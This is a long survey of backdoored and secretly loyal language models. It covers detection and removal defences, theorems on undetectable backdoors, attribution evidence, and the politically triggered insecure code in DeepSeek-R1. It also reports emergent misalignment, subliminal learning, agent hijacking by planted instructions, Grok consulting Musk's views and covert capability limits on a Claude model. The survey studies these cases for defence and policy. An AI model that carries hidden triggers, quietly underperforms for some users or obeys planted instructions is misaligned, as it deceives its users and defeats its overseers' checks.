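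Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed those features while the model was training on poisoned data, to stop backdoors from forming. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of a backdoor that disabled the model's refusals from 95% to 3%. It worked less well on backdoors that made a model refuse harmless requests, probably because these overlap with normal safety behaviour. In one smaller model, the success rate of the backdoor that gave dangerous advice fell only from 32% to 29%.

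#### How to tell whether removal has worked

Some of these repairs are fast. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for adapters that takes less than 20 seconds to construct and worked against five attacks on three models. It requires a base model that the defender already trusts.

A fast repair may not be permanent. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examined a method that cut an adapter backdoor's success rate from 60% to zero in under five seconds. Further training could still restore the backdoor from what remained in the weights. The researchers proposed a more thorough version and found no reactivation after one round of further training with any of five kinds of trigger. They tested only models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

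In the experiments, researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so they could measure how often it still worked after the repair. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check this. Some methods can't even be applied without the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, assumes that the defender already has it. Such a method could be used after a scanner had recovered the trigger, but not by itself on an unfamiliar model.

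*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines finding a backdoor with removing it. Diffusion language models produce text by gradually filling in blanks, instead of writing one token after another. The researchers used a scanner to locate the backdoor's trigger, then trained the model on 512 ordinary prompts to stop responding to it. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality. They also tested an attacker who tried to suppress the sign that the scanner looks for. In one such test, the backdoor's own success rate fell from 82% to 6%.

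False alarms do much less harm with removal than with detection. A hub cannot reject 9,690 clean models, but a cautious user could apply a 20-second repair to every adapter they download. This would avoid the base-rate problem entirely, provided that the repair left clean models almost unchanged.

### Could a backdoor be impossible to find?

Every detector here looks for some trace that a backdoor leaves. In 2022 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can avoid leaving such a trace. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proves two main results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

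The first is about a tester who can use the model but can't see its weights. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An attacker can build a classifier that misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, so no feasible amount of testing, however clever, would reveal any difference from the clean classifier.

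The second result is stronger, because it holds even when the defender can see the weights and the training data. It applies to some simple networks in which many of the weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses those numbers so that they look random to anyone without the key. Telling them from truly random numbers would require a computation that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

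Both results depend on such beliefs. The first assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is equivalent to assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The second needs a more specific assumption. For one type of network, it assumes that "continuous learning with errors" is hard to solve, a problem closely related to those behind some modern encryption.

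Neither result proves that someone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model whose weights are open to inspection. The second covers much simpler networks, and the backdoors in most experiments come from ordinary training, which leaves the traces that scanners find. Both results are also about detecting backdoors, not removing them. The 2022 paper discusses how a defender might weaken a backdoor by adding random noise to a model's inputs, without knowing whether the model has one.

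Several well-known assumptions about hard problems were disproved in autumn 2026, so it is reasonable to ask whether these still hold. The most famous was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved it, and Anthropic published its own refutation.

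The backdoor theorems require only that no attack runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so they do not rely on that hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithms are faster than exponential, but no one has shown that they run in polynomial time. Whether any 3-SAT algorithm can is the P versus NP question, which is still open. If one can, one-way functions do not exist, and the assumption behind both theorems is false.

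In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their models had found, and that these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Until the companies release the details, outsiders can't tell whether any of the weaknesses affects the problems that the second theorem depends on.

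## Establishing who did it and whether it was deliberate

Someone who finds harmful behaviour in a model's weights still has to establish whether anyone intended it, at what stage it entered the model, and who put it there. Evidence that settles one of these questions often doesn't settle the others.

In a model with a Lazarus edit, a handful of neurons produce one exact command when a trigger appears. Ordinary training would be extremely unlikely to do that by accident, so the edit was clearly deliberate, but anyone with a copy of the weights could have made it. When a famous company's model has a strange habit, people usually know who trained the model but disagree about whether the company wanted the habit.

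Investigators also have to establish intent for each behaviour separately. For example, a developer may deliberately train a model to refuse political questions, and the same training may make the model write worse code for certain people, an effect the developer didn't intend and may not know about.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The account that uploaded a model is a first lead. The hub's records may show when someone opened the account, what else they published and which internet addresses they used. These records identify a distributor, who may have copied the model from somebody else. An attacker can also use a throwaway account, take over an established one or imitate a well-known name, as the people behind the fake OpenAI release did.

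A signed model file can narrow down when harmful behaviour was introduced. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that a copy is identical. If a misbehaving copy doesn't match, someone changed it after the developer signed it. If it does match, the behaviour was already there, and the suspects are the developer, its staff, its data suppliers, or a thief who stole the key. Many published models have no signature, and even honest fine-tuning or compression produces a new file that the original signature doesn't cover.

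Signatures would be more useful if developers signed every checkpoint they saved during training. Investigators who knew the trigger could try it on each one and see when the behaviour first appeared. If it appeared in the April checkpoint but not the March one, they would need to search only the data and changes from the weeks between.

Training records come closest to showing intent. They can include the data, the code, and logs of who started each job or changed each file. For example, investigators might find many pairs of conversations that differ only in which politician the user supports, with a harmful answer in one and a normal answer in the other. Lamerton and Roger used pairs like these to keep their model's loyalty narrow, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a company to have such data.

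The suspect often holds the training records. A guilty developer can withhold or rewrite them, and an insider may be able to delete log entries. Investigators could check a record by repeating part of the training and comparing the resulting weights with the recorded ones, but this takes a lot of computing power, and small differences in hardware can change the result.

Lineage tests show which earlier model a checkpoint came from. Training normally starts from random weights, so separately trained models have very different weights even if they behave alike. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to its parent's, so a strong match is good evidence of descent. Investigators can then test the parent, and if it doesn't respond to the trigger, the harmful behavior was probably introduced after the parent's release.

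Such tests are needed because people rename models as they pass them on. The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and his colleague warn in the foreword to a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider the resulting versions far harder to trace than telecoms equipment.

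A lineage test based on weights cannot detect distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, because the two models' weights need not match even if they behave alike. Distillation is common. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, took billions of tokens of output from American models. A Chinese model that sounds like Claude may therefore be a separate network trained on Claude's answers.

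The trigger may suggest a target. A trigger that contains the internal name of one company's computers suggests that the attacker knew that company and wanted to reach it. But an attacker can choose any trigger, including one that throws suspicion on somebody else. Similarly, a model's loyalty to a particular politician would benefit that politician, but an enemy could have planted it to cause a scandal.

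### The DeepSeek-R1 study

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, is the clearest example of how hard it is to prove intent. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reported that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

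The researchers gave R1 a one-line system prompt saying it was a helpful assistant that generates code. In most tests they added a few words about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". These words were irrelevant to the programming task, so they should not have affected the security of the code. The researchers combined 121 versions of the system prompt with 50 tasks and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

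With no added words in the prompt, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, though relative to 19% it is about 43%. Nearly three-quarters of the code for the Tibetan system still had none of the flaws the researchers were counting.

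Each version of the prompt should have produced 250 replies, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable replies, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 22% and 33%. A team repeating this one comparison would need roughly 400 replies each with and without the trigger to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out a particularly bad result, because it gave the rate for one very specific customer and not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. If researchers choose the worst of 120 results, chance will usually have exaggerated it. However, CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, and one chance result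 wouldn't explain a pattern across several related subjects.

Another language model scored the code. It agreed with a person's judgement of whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 samples, so its error rate is about as large as the effect. Mistakes that were equally common with and without the trigger words would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Mistakes could create a false gap only if something about the politically sensitive code, such as the names in it, made the scoring model more likely to label it vulnerable.

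The team also had R1 build a complete website for a Uyghur community, using a prompt with several triggers. The site looked finished, with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but anyone could open the panel and see users' private data. When the team repeated the test, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Sites built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

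R1's refusals were easier to see. It declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases it wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, then refused in one sentence. The researchers ran the downloaded model themselves, without the filters that DeepSeek might apply in its app, so both the refusals and the insecure code came from the weights. This doesn't show whether the behaviour came from pretraining or from later training.

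### Sabotage, side effect or contaminated data?

Sabotage and censorship would both explain the list of trigger words, so the list can't be used to choose between them. The words name groups that the Chinese state treats as opponents, and they are also the subjects on which a Chinese company has to censor its model.

The refusals count against sabotage. An attacker who wanted Falun Gong to run insecure software would want the model to supply it every time, and refusing nearly half the requests warns the target that something is wrong. The clumsiness of some flaws also counts against it. In one example, the code wasn't valid PHP, the language requested. But a careful saboteur might well prefer a small increase in ordinary-looking mistakes, so the small effect doesn't rule out sabotage.

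CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code may be a side effect of training R1 to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. R1 might have learned from that training to associate certain names with something bad, and might therefore respond badly in general when they appear, including when it writes code.

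#### Emergent misalignment

This idea draws on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over humans, while the original model gave none.

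The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write bad code. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. In another version, the training examples included insecure code only after a trigger, and the trained model gave hostile answers only after that trigger. A tester who didn't know that model's history might conclude that someone had planted a backdoor to make it hate people, although nobody had trained it to say anything hateful.

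The result makes it credible, but does not prove, that R1's bad code is accidental. Betley and colleagues trained a model on bad code and it became hostile, whereas R1 would have learned hostile or evasive political answers and begun writing bad code as a result. Researchers could test this by training a clean model on censored political answers and then checking its code. They could also test a version of R1 with the censorship trained out, such as R1 1776, which the American company Perplexity released in February 2025. If the gap in code quality disappeared along with the censorship, the side-effect explanation would be much stronger.

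Some of the study's prompts allow another check because they describe the customer as "run by the Islamic State", a terrorist group that is not a particular target of Chinese censorship. If R1 simply writes worse code for any group it associates with harm, its code should be worse for these prompts too, and perhaps Western models would show the same effect. The article gives no figures for that comparison.

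#### Contaminated data and subliminal learning

The third explanation is that the behaviour came from the training data and DeepSeek did nothing to cause it. Chinese text about Tibet or Falun Gong is often hostile because the state controls what people can publish, so a model could learn the association in pretraining, before any political training. DeepSeek has published the base model it trained R1 from, so researchers could look for the effect there. Finding it in the base model would suggest that it came from pretraining, while finding it only in R1 would suggest that it came from a later stage.

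Data generated by other models is harder to check because of subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait. In the owl experiment mentioned earlier, researchers told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. A second model trained on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. A misaligned model could pass on its misalignment in the same way.

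A developer could therefore produce a misbehaving model from data that any reviewer would approve, while keeping honest records of everything it did. Investigators do have a clue, because the transfer worked when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones and generally failed otherwise. The numbers probably carry the trait as small statistical patterns that affect only a network whose weights are very similar to those of the model that generated them.

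For this reason, R1 is unlikely to have picked up habits through subliminal learning from American models, which have different weights. Ordinary distillation could still have passed on habits that are visible in the text. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used outputs from American models to train R1, and that Chinese companies check the outputs they collect for defensive countermeasures. A company might therefore be able to plant something in copies of its model. Nothing in the CrowdStrike results suggests that this happened, and an American developer would have little reason to make R1 write bad code for Tibetans.

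The smaller versions of R1 give a clearer example of inherited behaviour. DeepSeek made them by training existing models on R1's answers. When CrowdStrike tested one based on Meta's Llama, it found much the same biases, often in a more extreme form. An unconnected company doing the same training could have ended up with a biased model without intending to or knowing it.

Of the three explanations, the two most likely seem to be a side effect of political training and politically slanted data, and both could easily have contributed. Sabotage is possible, but the study contains no evidence that favors it over an accident.

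People who cite the study often leave out that uncertainty. Uren quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, as saying the study showed that the CCP "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our ...". In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) mentioned the vulnerable code for Tibetans and Uyghurs while discussing how developers might trigger their models. Lohn argued that Beijing has the same worry about foreign models, and that this shows in its demands on Chinese developers.

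### Tests on newer models

Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, came closest to a replication in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). In May 2026 it tested four Chinese models and one American model, mainly comparing a neutral prompt with one that described the user as working for the US government.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score with the US government prompt |
|---|---|
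| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 | +5% for one and +20% for the other |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and that it saw no model insert a backdoor into the code. The result for Qwen3-Coder is more troubling than the one for R1, because censorship training could easily give a model bad associations with Falun Gong, but it is less obvious why it would do the same for an American federal agency.

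Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 test runs, but the company scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That is about 200 for each model, spread over many tasks, customers and user descriptions. Booz Allen gives no margins of error for the changes, so readers can't tell whether an increase of 5% or 20% is more than chance.

Booz Allen also ran prompts about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong but gives no code-security figures for them, so its work neither confirms nor contradicts the most disputed part of the R1 study. Its appendix says that the Chinese models refused "in all cases" to build American government tools aimed at China, but its chart shows no model refusing more than 80% of the time. The company sells this kind of testing and wants the government to ban the models, which is a reason to have someone independent repeat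 the tests but not to dismiss the results.

Kimi K2.5 also refused politically sensitive requests, often citing Chinese law, but its code got no worse with the US government prompt. So censorship training doesn't always damage a model's code, at least for that kind of user. When MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defence software, its written reasoning quoted a rule against helping with military work, but the model still wrote the software, with more errors than usual. Part of the problem may be that a conflict between refusing and helping makes a model do the job badly. That would be a fault in the training, and the rule in this example wasn't specifically Chinese.

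### Grok and Elon Musk's views

The same questions arise with American models. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about divisive subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The searches were visible in the model's reasoning. Users who got Grok to reveal its system prompt found no instruction to consult Musk.

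xAI said that nobody had intended this. In its account, when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Since it knew that xAI had made it, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so that it could "align itself with the company". xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to reach its own conclusions.

xAI's account is plausible, because a model that knows who owns its maker and has a search tool could end up searching for that owner without special training. But xAI also has the most to lose from a different explanation, and outsiders have no training records to check its account against. One informative test would be to tell the same model that another company had built it. If it then searched for that company's owner, it would be following a general rule about employers, as xAI says. If it still searched for Musk, the preference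 would be more specific and harder to explain as an accident.

The case does not meet the definition used for secret loyalties, because nobody has shown that anyone caused the behaviour on purpose and the model did not conceal it. Uren mentions that later, in November 2025, Grok insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Uren compares Grok with R1 and concludes that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. That seems right for R1, but for Grok it assumes that someone imposed the ideology, which is disputed.

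### What CAISI's evaluations covered

The US government's testers at CAISI have published several evaluations of Chinese models. These measured known weaknesses and known political subjects.

| Model | Published | Security | Political alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Agents much easier to hijack, and models much easier to jailbreak, than US ones | Repeated four times as many misleading CCP narratives as US models |
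| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not reported | Matched about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models | Not reported |

Hijacking an agent means hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, so that it abandons the user's task and follows the attacker. In the first evaluation, CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

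The political slant was small in absolute terms. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Three months later, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese but less censored in English. CAISI had added questions to the test by then, so the two evaluations' percentages aren't comparable.

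Weak security is poor evidence of malice. Someone who plants a backdoor normally wants to be the only one who can use it, but a model that is easy to hijack helps every attacker, including those who would use it against the Chinese government. Security can also improve quickly. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked. The model also resisted attacks that an automated system refined by trial and error for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American models. This suggests that the earlier weaknesses came from a lack of effort or experience.

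None of these published findings includes a search for hidden triggers. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation covered only the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 was about hacking ability. A model could do well in all these tests and still have a backdoor. Even the CrowdStrike method, which changes the customer but not the task, finds only triggers that the testers think to try.

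### Restrictions or common standards

American companies adopted Chinese models quickly while this evidence was still limited. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts Chinese models' share of global AI workloads at 1% in late 2024 and 30% a year later. The dispute over what to do about these models is largely about who should bear the burden of proof and what they should have to prove.

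Supporters of restrictions think a model should be proven trustworthy before it is used. Booz Allen wants the US government to block Chinese models by default in its own systems and in critical infrastructure, since nobody can prove them trustworthy. It points out that China does not let American models operate there without approval, which none has received. It also cites American telecoms networks, which adopted cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE and then spent billions of dollars replacing it. Insecure code might be even harder to remove, because developers build it into other products and nobody records which model wrote it.

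CNAS (2026), a report from an American security think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese systems gives Beijing leverage and spreads vulnerabilities "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". On this view, it hardly matters whether anyone acted deliberately. There is a legal precedent for ignoring intent. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how the US Commerce Department banned products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. The department acted because Russian law can compel companies to help the intelligence services, and it did not need to show that the software had done anything wrong. China's National Intelligence Law imposes similar obligations.

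In November 2026 the two House committees mostly took this side. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But their 12 recommendations also include systematic testing, a standard for where companies get their models, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product.

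Fedasiuk opposes a general ban because he thinks it would be unenforceable. People can download the models from dozens of other sites, and a ban would also cover thousands of altered versions by developers with no connection to China's security services. He proposes minimum safety standards for any model that American cloud companies distribute, documents showing where the model came from, and automated scans for known signs of poisoning. He concedes that no certificate could guarantee a model has no backdoor. He wants these measures to make poisoning harder and to settle who is liable when it happens.

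Fedasiuk says that backdoors in weights are "not a theoretical problem". Part of his evidence is a scan that found 352,000 suspicious files among models on Hugging Face, but this is evidence of possible malware, not of altered weights. The standards he proposes would probably work much better against infected files than against hidden behaviour.

The Just Security article takes a position between the two. It proposes that the government first test Chinese models and publish the results, then write standards that apply to every model, American or foreign, and finally restrict the models that fail. Restrictions based on published evidence would be easier to defend in court and harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. The article estimates that a strong testing programme at CAISI would cost $60 million a year.

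This is attractive because it would replace suspicion of a country with evidence about a model, but the tests can't yet provide all the evidence it needs. The Just Security article lists backdoors among the things testers can measure, but no detector has yet been shown to reliably establish that an unfamiliar model has none. The article also says CAISI has found that alignment with the party deepens with each new Chinese model in every language. CAISI's published results don't support that. Kimi K2 Thinking was less censored in English than an older DeepSeek model, and the next two evaluations included no results on the subject.

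A ban based on country of origin would keep out a model that a Chinese developer had sabotaged only if the model still carried its original name, and it wouldn't address an American model that an insider or a poisoned dataset had compromised. Common standards would at least apply to both models, and a government could combine them with a stricter rule for military systems, where trusting the wrong model would do the most harm.

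Either policy depends on knowing which model a product contains. According to Just Security, two popular American coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated models from the company that makes GLM-5.2. A defence contractor that buys software written with one of these tools may have no record of which model wrote it, so provenance records would be useful under either policy.

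## Which attackers have reason to do this

Anyone able to train a malicious model usually has other ways to get what they want, such as ordinary malware, stolen passwords, a bribed employee, or instructions planted where the victim's existing AI agent will read them. Training makes sense only if four conditions hold. The victim must adopt the model, and the model must have access to something valuable. The attacker must be able to recognise the right victim, or not care who the victim is. Finally, the attack must be worth more than the best alternative. In rough terms:

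value of the attack = chance of adoption × chance of useful access × chance of reaching the right target × gain − cost − (chance of discovery × penalty)

Nobody has reliable numbers for these terms, but the sum still shows why a backdoor that takes little effort to plant isn't automatically attractive, since that effort is only one of the terms.

### Banerjee and Aarne's ranking

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because states have strong motives, large budgets and a record of similar operations. They rate both insiders and terrorist organisations "moderately likely" to try, but expect terrorists to succeed less often than states. They also list misaligned AI agents that might tamper with their successors, but such tampering falls outside malicious training because no person would have intended it. They leave out criminals, who they think have too little to gain.

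Forethought gives a similar list of foreign powers, company employees and misaligned AI systems. But Forethought was considering catastrophic attacks, and Banerjee and Aarne limited their report to the most advanced models. A thief or a business rival could use a small open-weight model, so the ranking applies less to them.

| Attacker | Hardest condition to meet | Easier alternative | What discovery could cost |
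|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Earning more than from simpler attacks | Malware, stolen passwords, planted instructions | Often only a throwaway account |
| Commercial competitors | Getting a rival to adopt the model | Bribing staff, or openly refusing to supply a rival | Lawsuits, prosecution and lost customers |
| States | Hitting chosen targets and nobody else | Hacking, spies, data from hosted services | Retaliation and lost exports |
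| AI company employees | Getting a change past colleagues | Stealing weights or secrets | Their job and possibly prison |
| AI company executives | Keeping the staff from finding out | Changing company policy openly | Their position and possibly prison |
| Terrorist groups | Getting anyone to adopt the model | Physical attacks | Military retaliation or prosecution |

### Criminals

Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering with a model is less profitable than ransomware or data theft and takes more skill. They look most closely at market manipulation. A criminal would bias a model that investment firms use toward certain shares, buy those shares first, and profit when the firms' purchases raised the price. They doubt that this would be profitable, because nobody can predict how much a model's advice will affect real trades, the timing would be difficult, and regulators watch for unusual trading.

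The argument about skill has weakened since AI agents began planting simple backdoors, and Mada needed only about $30 of computing to plant his. But planting the backdoor was probably never the main obstacle, because a criminal still has to persuade people to use the model and then make money from the access.

The spread of agents that hold passwords matters more than the falling cost. Suppose 1,000 people download a fake model, and malware in its files infects 400 of their computers. A backdoor in the weights can steal something only if the victim runs the model as an agent with access to valuable accounts. If 2% do, the backdoor reaches 20 victims, far fewer than the malware. If 30% do, it reaches 300, which is still fewer. But if better scanning also cut the malware infections to 100, the backdoor would reach three times as many victims as the malware. These numbers are invented, but both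 the wider use of such agents and the better scanning are plausible.

Criminals would also compare a backdoor with planted instructions, which can hijack a model the victim already uses. Planted instructions require no training, and the attacker doesn't have to get the victim to adopt a new model. They will become less useful as models get better at resisting them, and GLM-5.2's results in CAISI's tests suggest that open-weight models are improving. A backdoor might then become more attractive, because its maker has trained the model to obey.

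For now, criminals can spread ordinary malware using just the name of a popular AI product. Trend Micro found a campaign that used Claude Code as one of its lures. The criminals did not need to build a working model, because victims only had to want the product.

Discovery deters criminals less than it deters other attackers. A thief who publishes a backdoored model and empties accounts within two days may not care if someone finds the backdoor later. Banerjee and Aarne are probably right about criminals and frontier models, but crude backdoors in small downloadable agents seem a realistic next step for criminals, especially if scanners make infected files less profitable.

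### Commercial competitors

A company that wanted to harm a rival through a model would first have to get the rival to use it. Few companies would knowingly give sensitive work to a competitor's model, so the attacker would probably have to publish the model under a false name and hope the rival adopted it. Bribing one of the rival's employees would be more direct, and the employee could pick out the documents worth stealing.

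AI suppliers are the exception, because some of their customers build competing AI products. The supplier already has the access and can often recognise a rival from an account name or the work itself. There appears to be no documented case of a company using a supplied model to spy on a competitor or secretly sabotage its work. The closest known case involves Anthropic, and its purpose is disputed.

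#### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safeguards. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that one paragraph of the card disclosed that the model would give weaker help with advanced AI development without telling the user. By contrast, Fable 5 visibly passed requests involving hacking or biology to a less powerful model. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

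In the original wording quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it worked, or use a small trained add-on to its weights. The add-on would be a trained change that made the model worse for a particular group of customers.

Anthropic gave safety as its main reason. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said in the card that it was concerned about speeding up developers who might lack "commensurate safeguards". It also noted there that its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Critics saw a commercial motive. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back.

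The limits don't fit the definition of a secret loyalty, because Anthropic had published them, though users who hadn't read the card wouldn't have known about them. They do show that a supplier can meet the first three conditions with little trouble, and that customers can punish it quickly. Criticism began within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on June 11. But critics learned of the limits from Anthropic's own document, and nobody knows how long users would have taken to notice them from the model's answers.

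Distrust continued after the limits ended. In late November, MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reported that an accusation of sabotage had drawn nearly 3 million views. One developer compared two image models trained on the same artist's work. The one built with Claude looked worse after 24,000 training steps than the one built with Google's Gemini did after 4,000. Anthropic replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and called the hidden limits in June a mistake.

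A single comparison like this can't distinguish sabotage from bad code, which every current model sometimes writes. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) adds that the complaints covered many uses besides AI research, which fits ordinary mistakes better than a plan to hold back rivals. A fair test would give the model the same task many times, sometimes describing the user as a competitor, and have people score the code without knowing how the user was described.

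Hetzscholdt's *AI providers have already used their control over access* (2026), a newsletter article written by ChatGPT, says that the evaluation group METR looked for deliberate underperformance in November. It reportedly found many refusals but no meaningful sabotage, and acknowledged that its methods could miss subtle cases. METR's own account would be better evidence than this summary.

#### Cheaper ways to hold back a rival

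A supplier that wants to hinder a competitor can stop serving it. Hetzscholdt's article describes Anthropic restricting access for the coding company Windsurf in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it, and cutting off OpenAI that August. Such decisions may raise questions of competition law, but they don't require the supplier to deceive anyone.

AI companies can also poison the data that rivals copy from them. alex000kim's *Claude Code source leak* (2026) describes a switch in Claude Code's leaked code that adds descriptions of fake tools to the text the model receives. A company that recorded this traffic to train its own model would collect the fakes too. This is a mild form of data poisoning that affects only competitors who copy the traffic. The switch's existence does not show how often Anthropic used it.

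An attacker could also gain by inflating the victim's bills. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model's answers longer when a trigger appears. A rival could use it to raise a company's costs, and a service that charges by the token would profit directly. Customers tend to watch their bills, though, so they would soon notice a large increase.

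#### What a company stands to lose

Volkswagen is a precedent for hiding bad behaviour in a product. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, much as a backdoored model behaves well when someone tests it. Independent road tests exposed the higher emissions, and the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the main American claims. Volkswagen was deceiving regulators and its own customers, not attacking a competitor, but the case shows that a large company may take such a risk.

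A penalty deters a company only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the expected gain. If sabotaging a rival would earn $10 million and there is a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. A supplier with $10 billion in annual sales would lose $500 million a year if the scandal drove away 5% of its business, so the sabotage would not be worth the risk even without fines. A small company with no reputation to protect has much less to lose. A victim that sues may be able to force the attacker to hand over its training records, which are the best evidence of intent.

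Major suppliers therefore seem unlikely to adopt sabotage as a business strategy. A company is more likely to secretly limit its model for a reason it considers legitimate, as Anthropic did, and unintentionally hurt competitors.

### States

States have more reason than other attackers to accept a high cost and a long wait. Ordinary hacking takes separate work for each target, and it often uses up "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Even a rich state has a limited supply of zero-days. One altered coding model could put flaws into thousands of organisations' software, and those flaws would remain after the organisations replaced the model.

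Alibaba's Qwen models are already widely used, with more than 700 million downloads according to Fedasiuk. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help select targets. But an American military network is unlikely to run a Chinese model, so China would probably have to get inside an American AI company to reach the most valuable users. Planting a backdoor in a Chinese model would be much easier, but it would mostly reach businesses and researchers.

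A state can do much of its ordinary spying without a backdoor. Fedasiuk points out that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 service can carry up to 100,000 words, including company code and earlier conversations. China's intelligence services could demand that data from DeepSeek. A backdoor would help only if customers ran the model on their own computers or the state wanted to change what the model did.

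A state would have the best reason to train a malicious model for sabotage inside a closed network and for slanted analysis, because the alternatives are weakest there. Malware on an isolated computer can't receive new orders, whereas a model could recognise the situation and act without them. An ordinary virus can't persuade an analyst to underestimate an enemy's missile production, although using a model to do this is still hypothetical.

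#### The comparison with software supply chains

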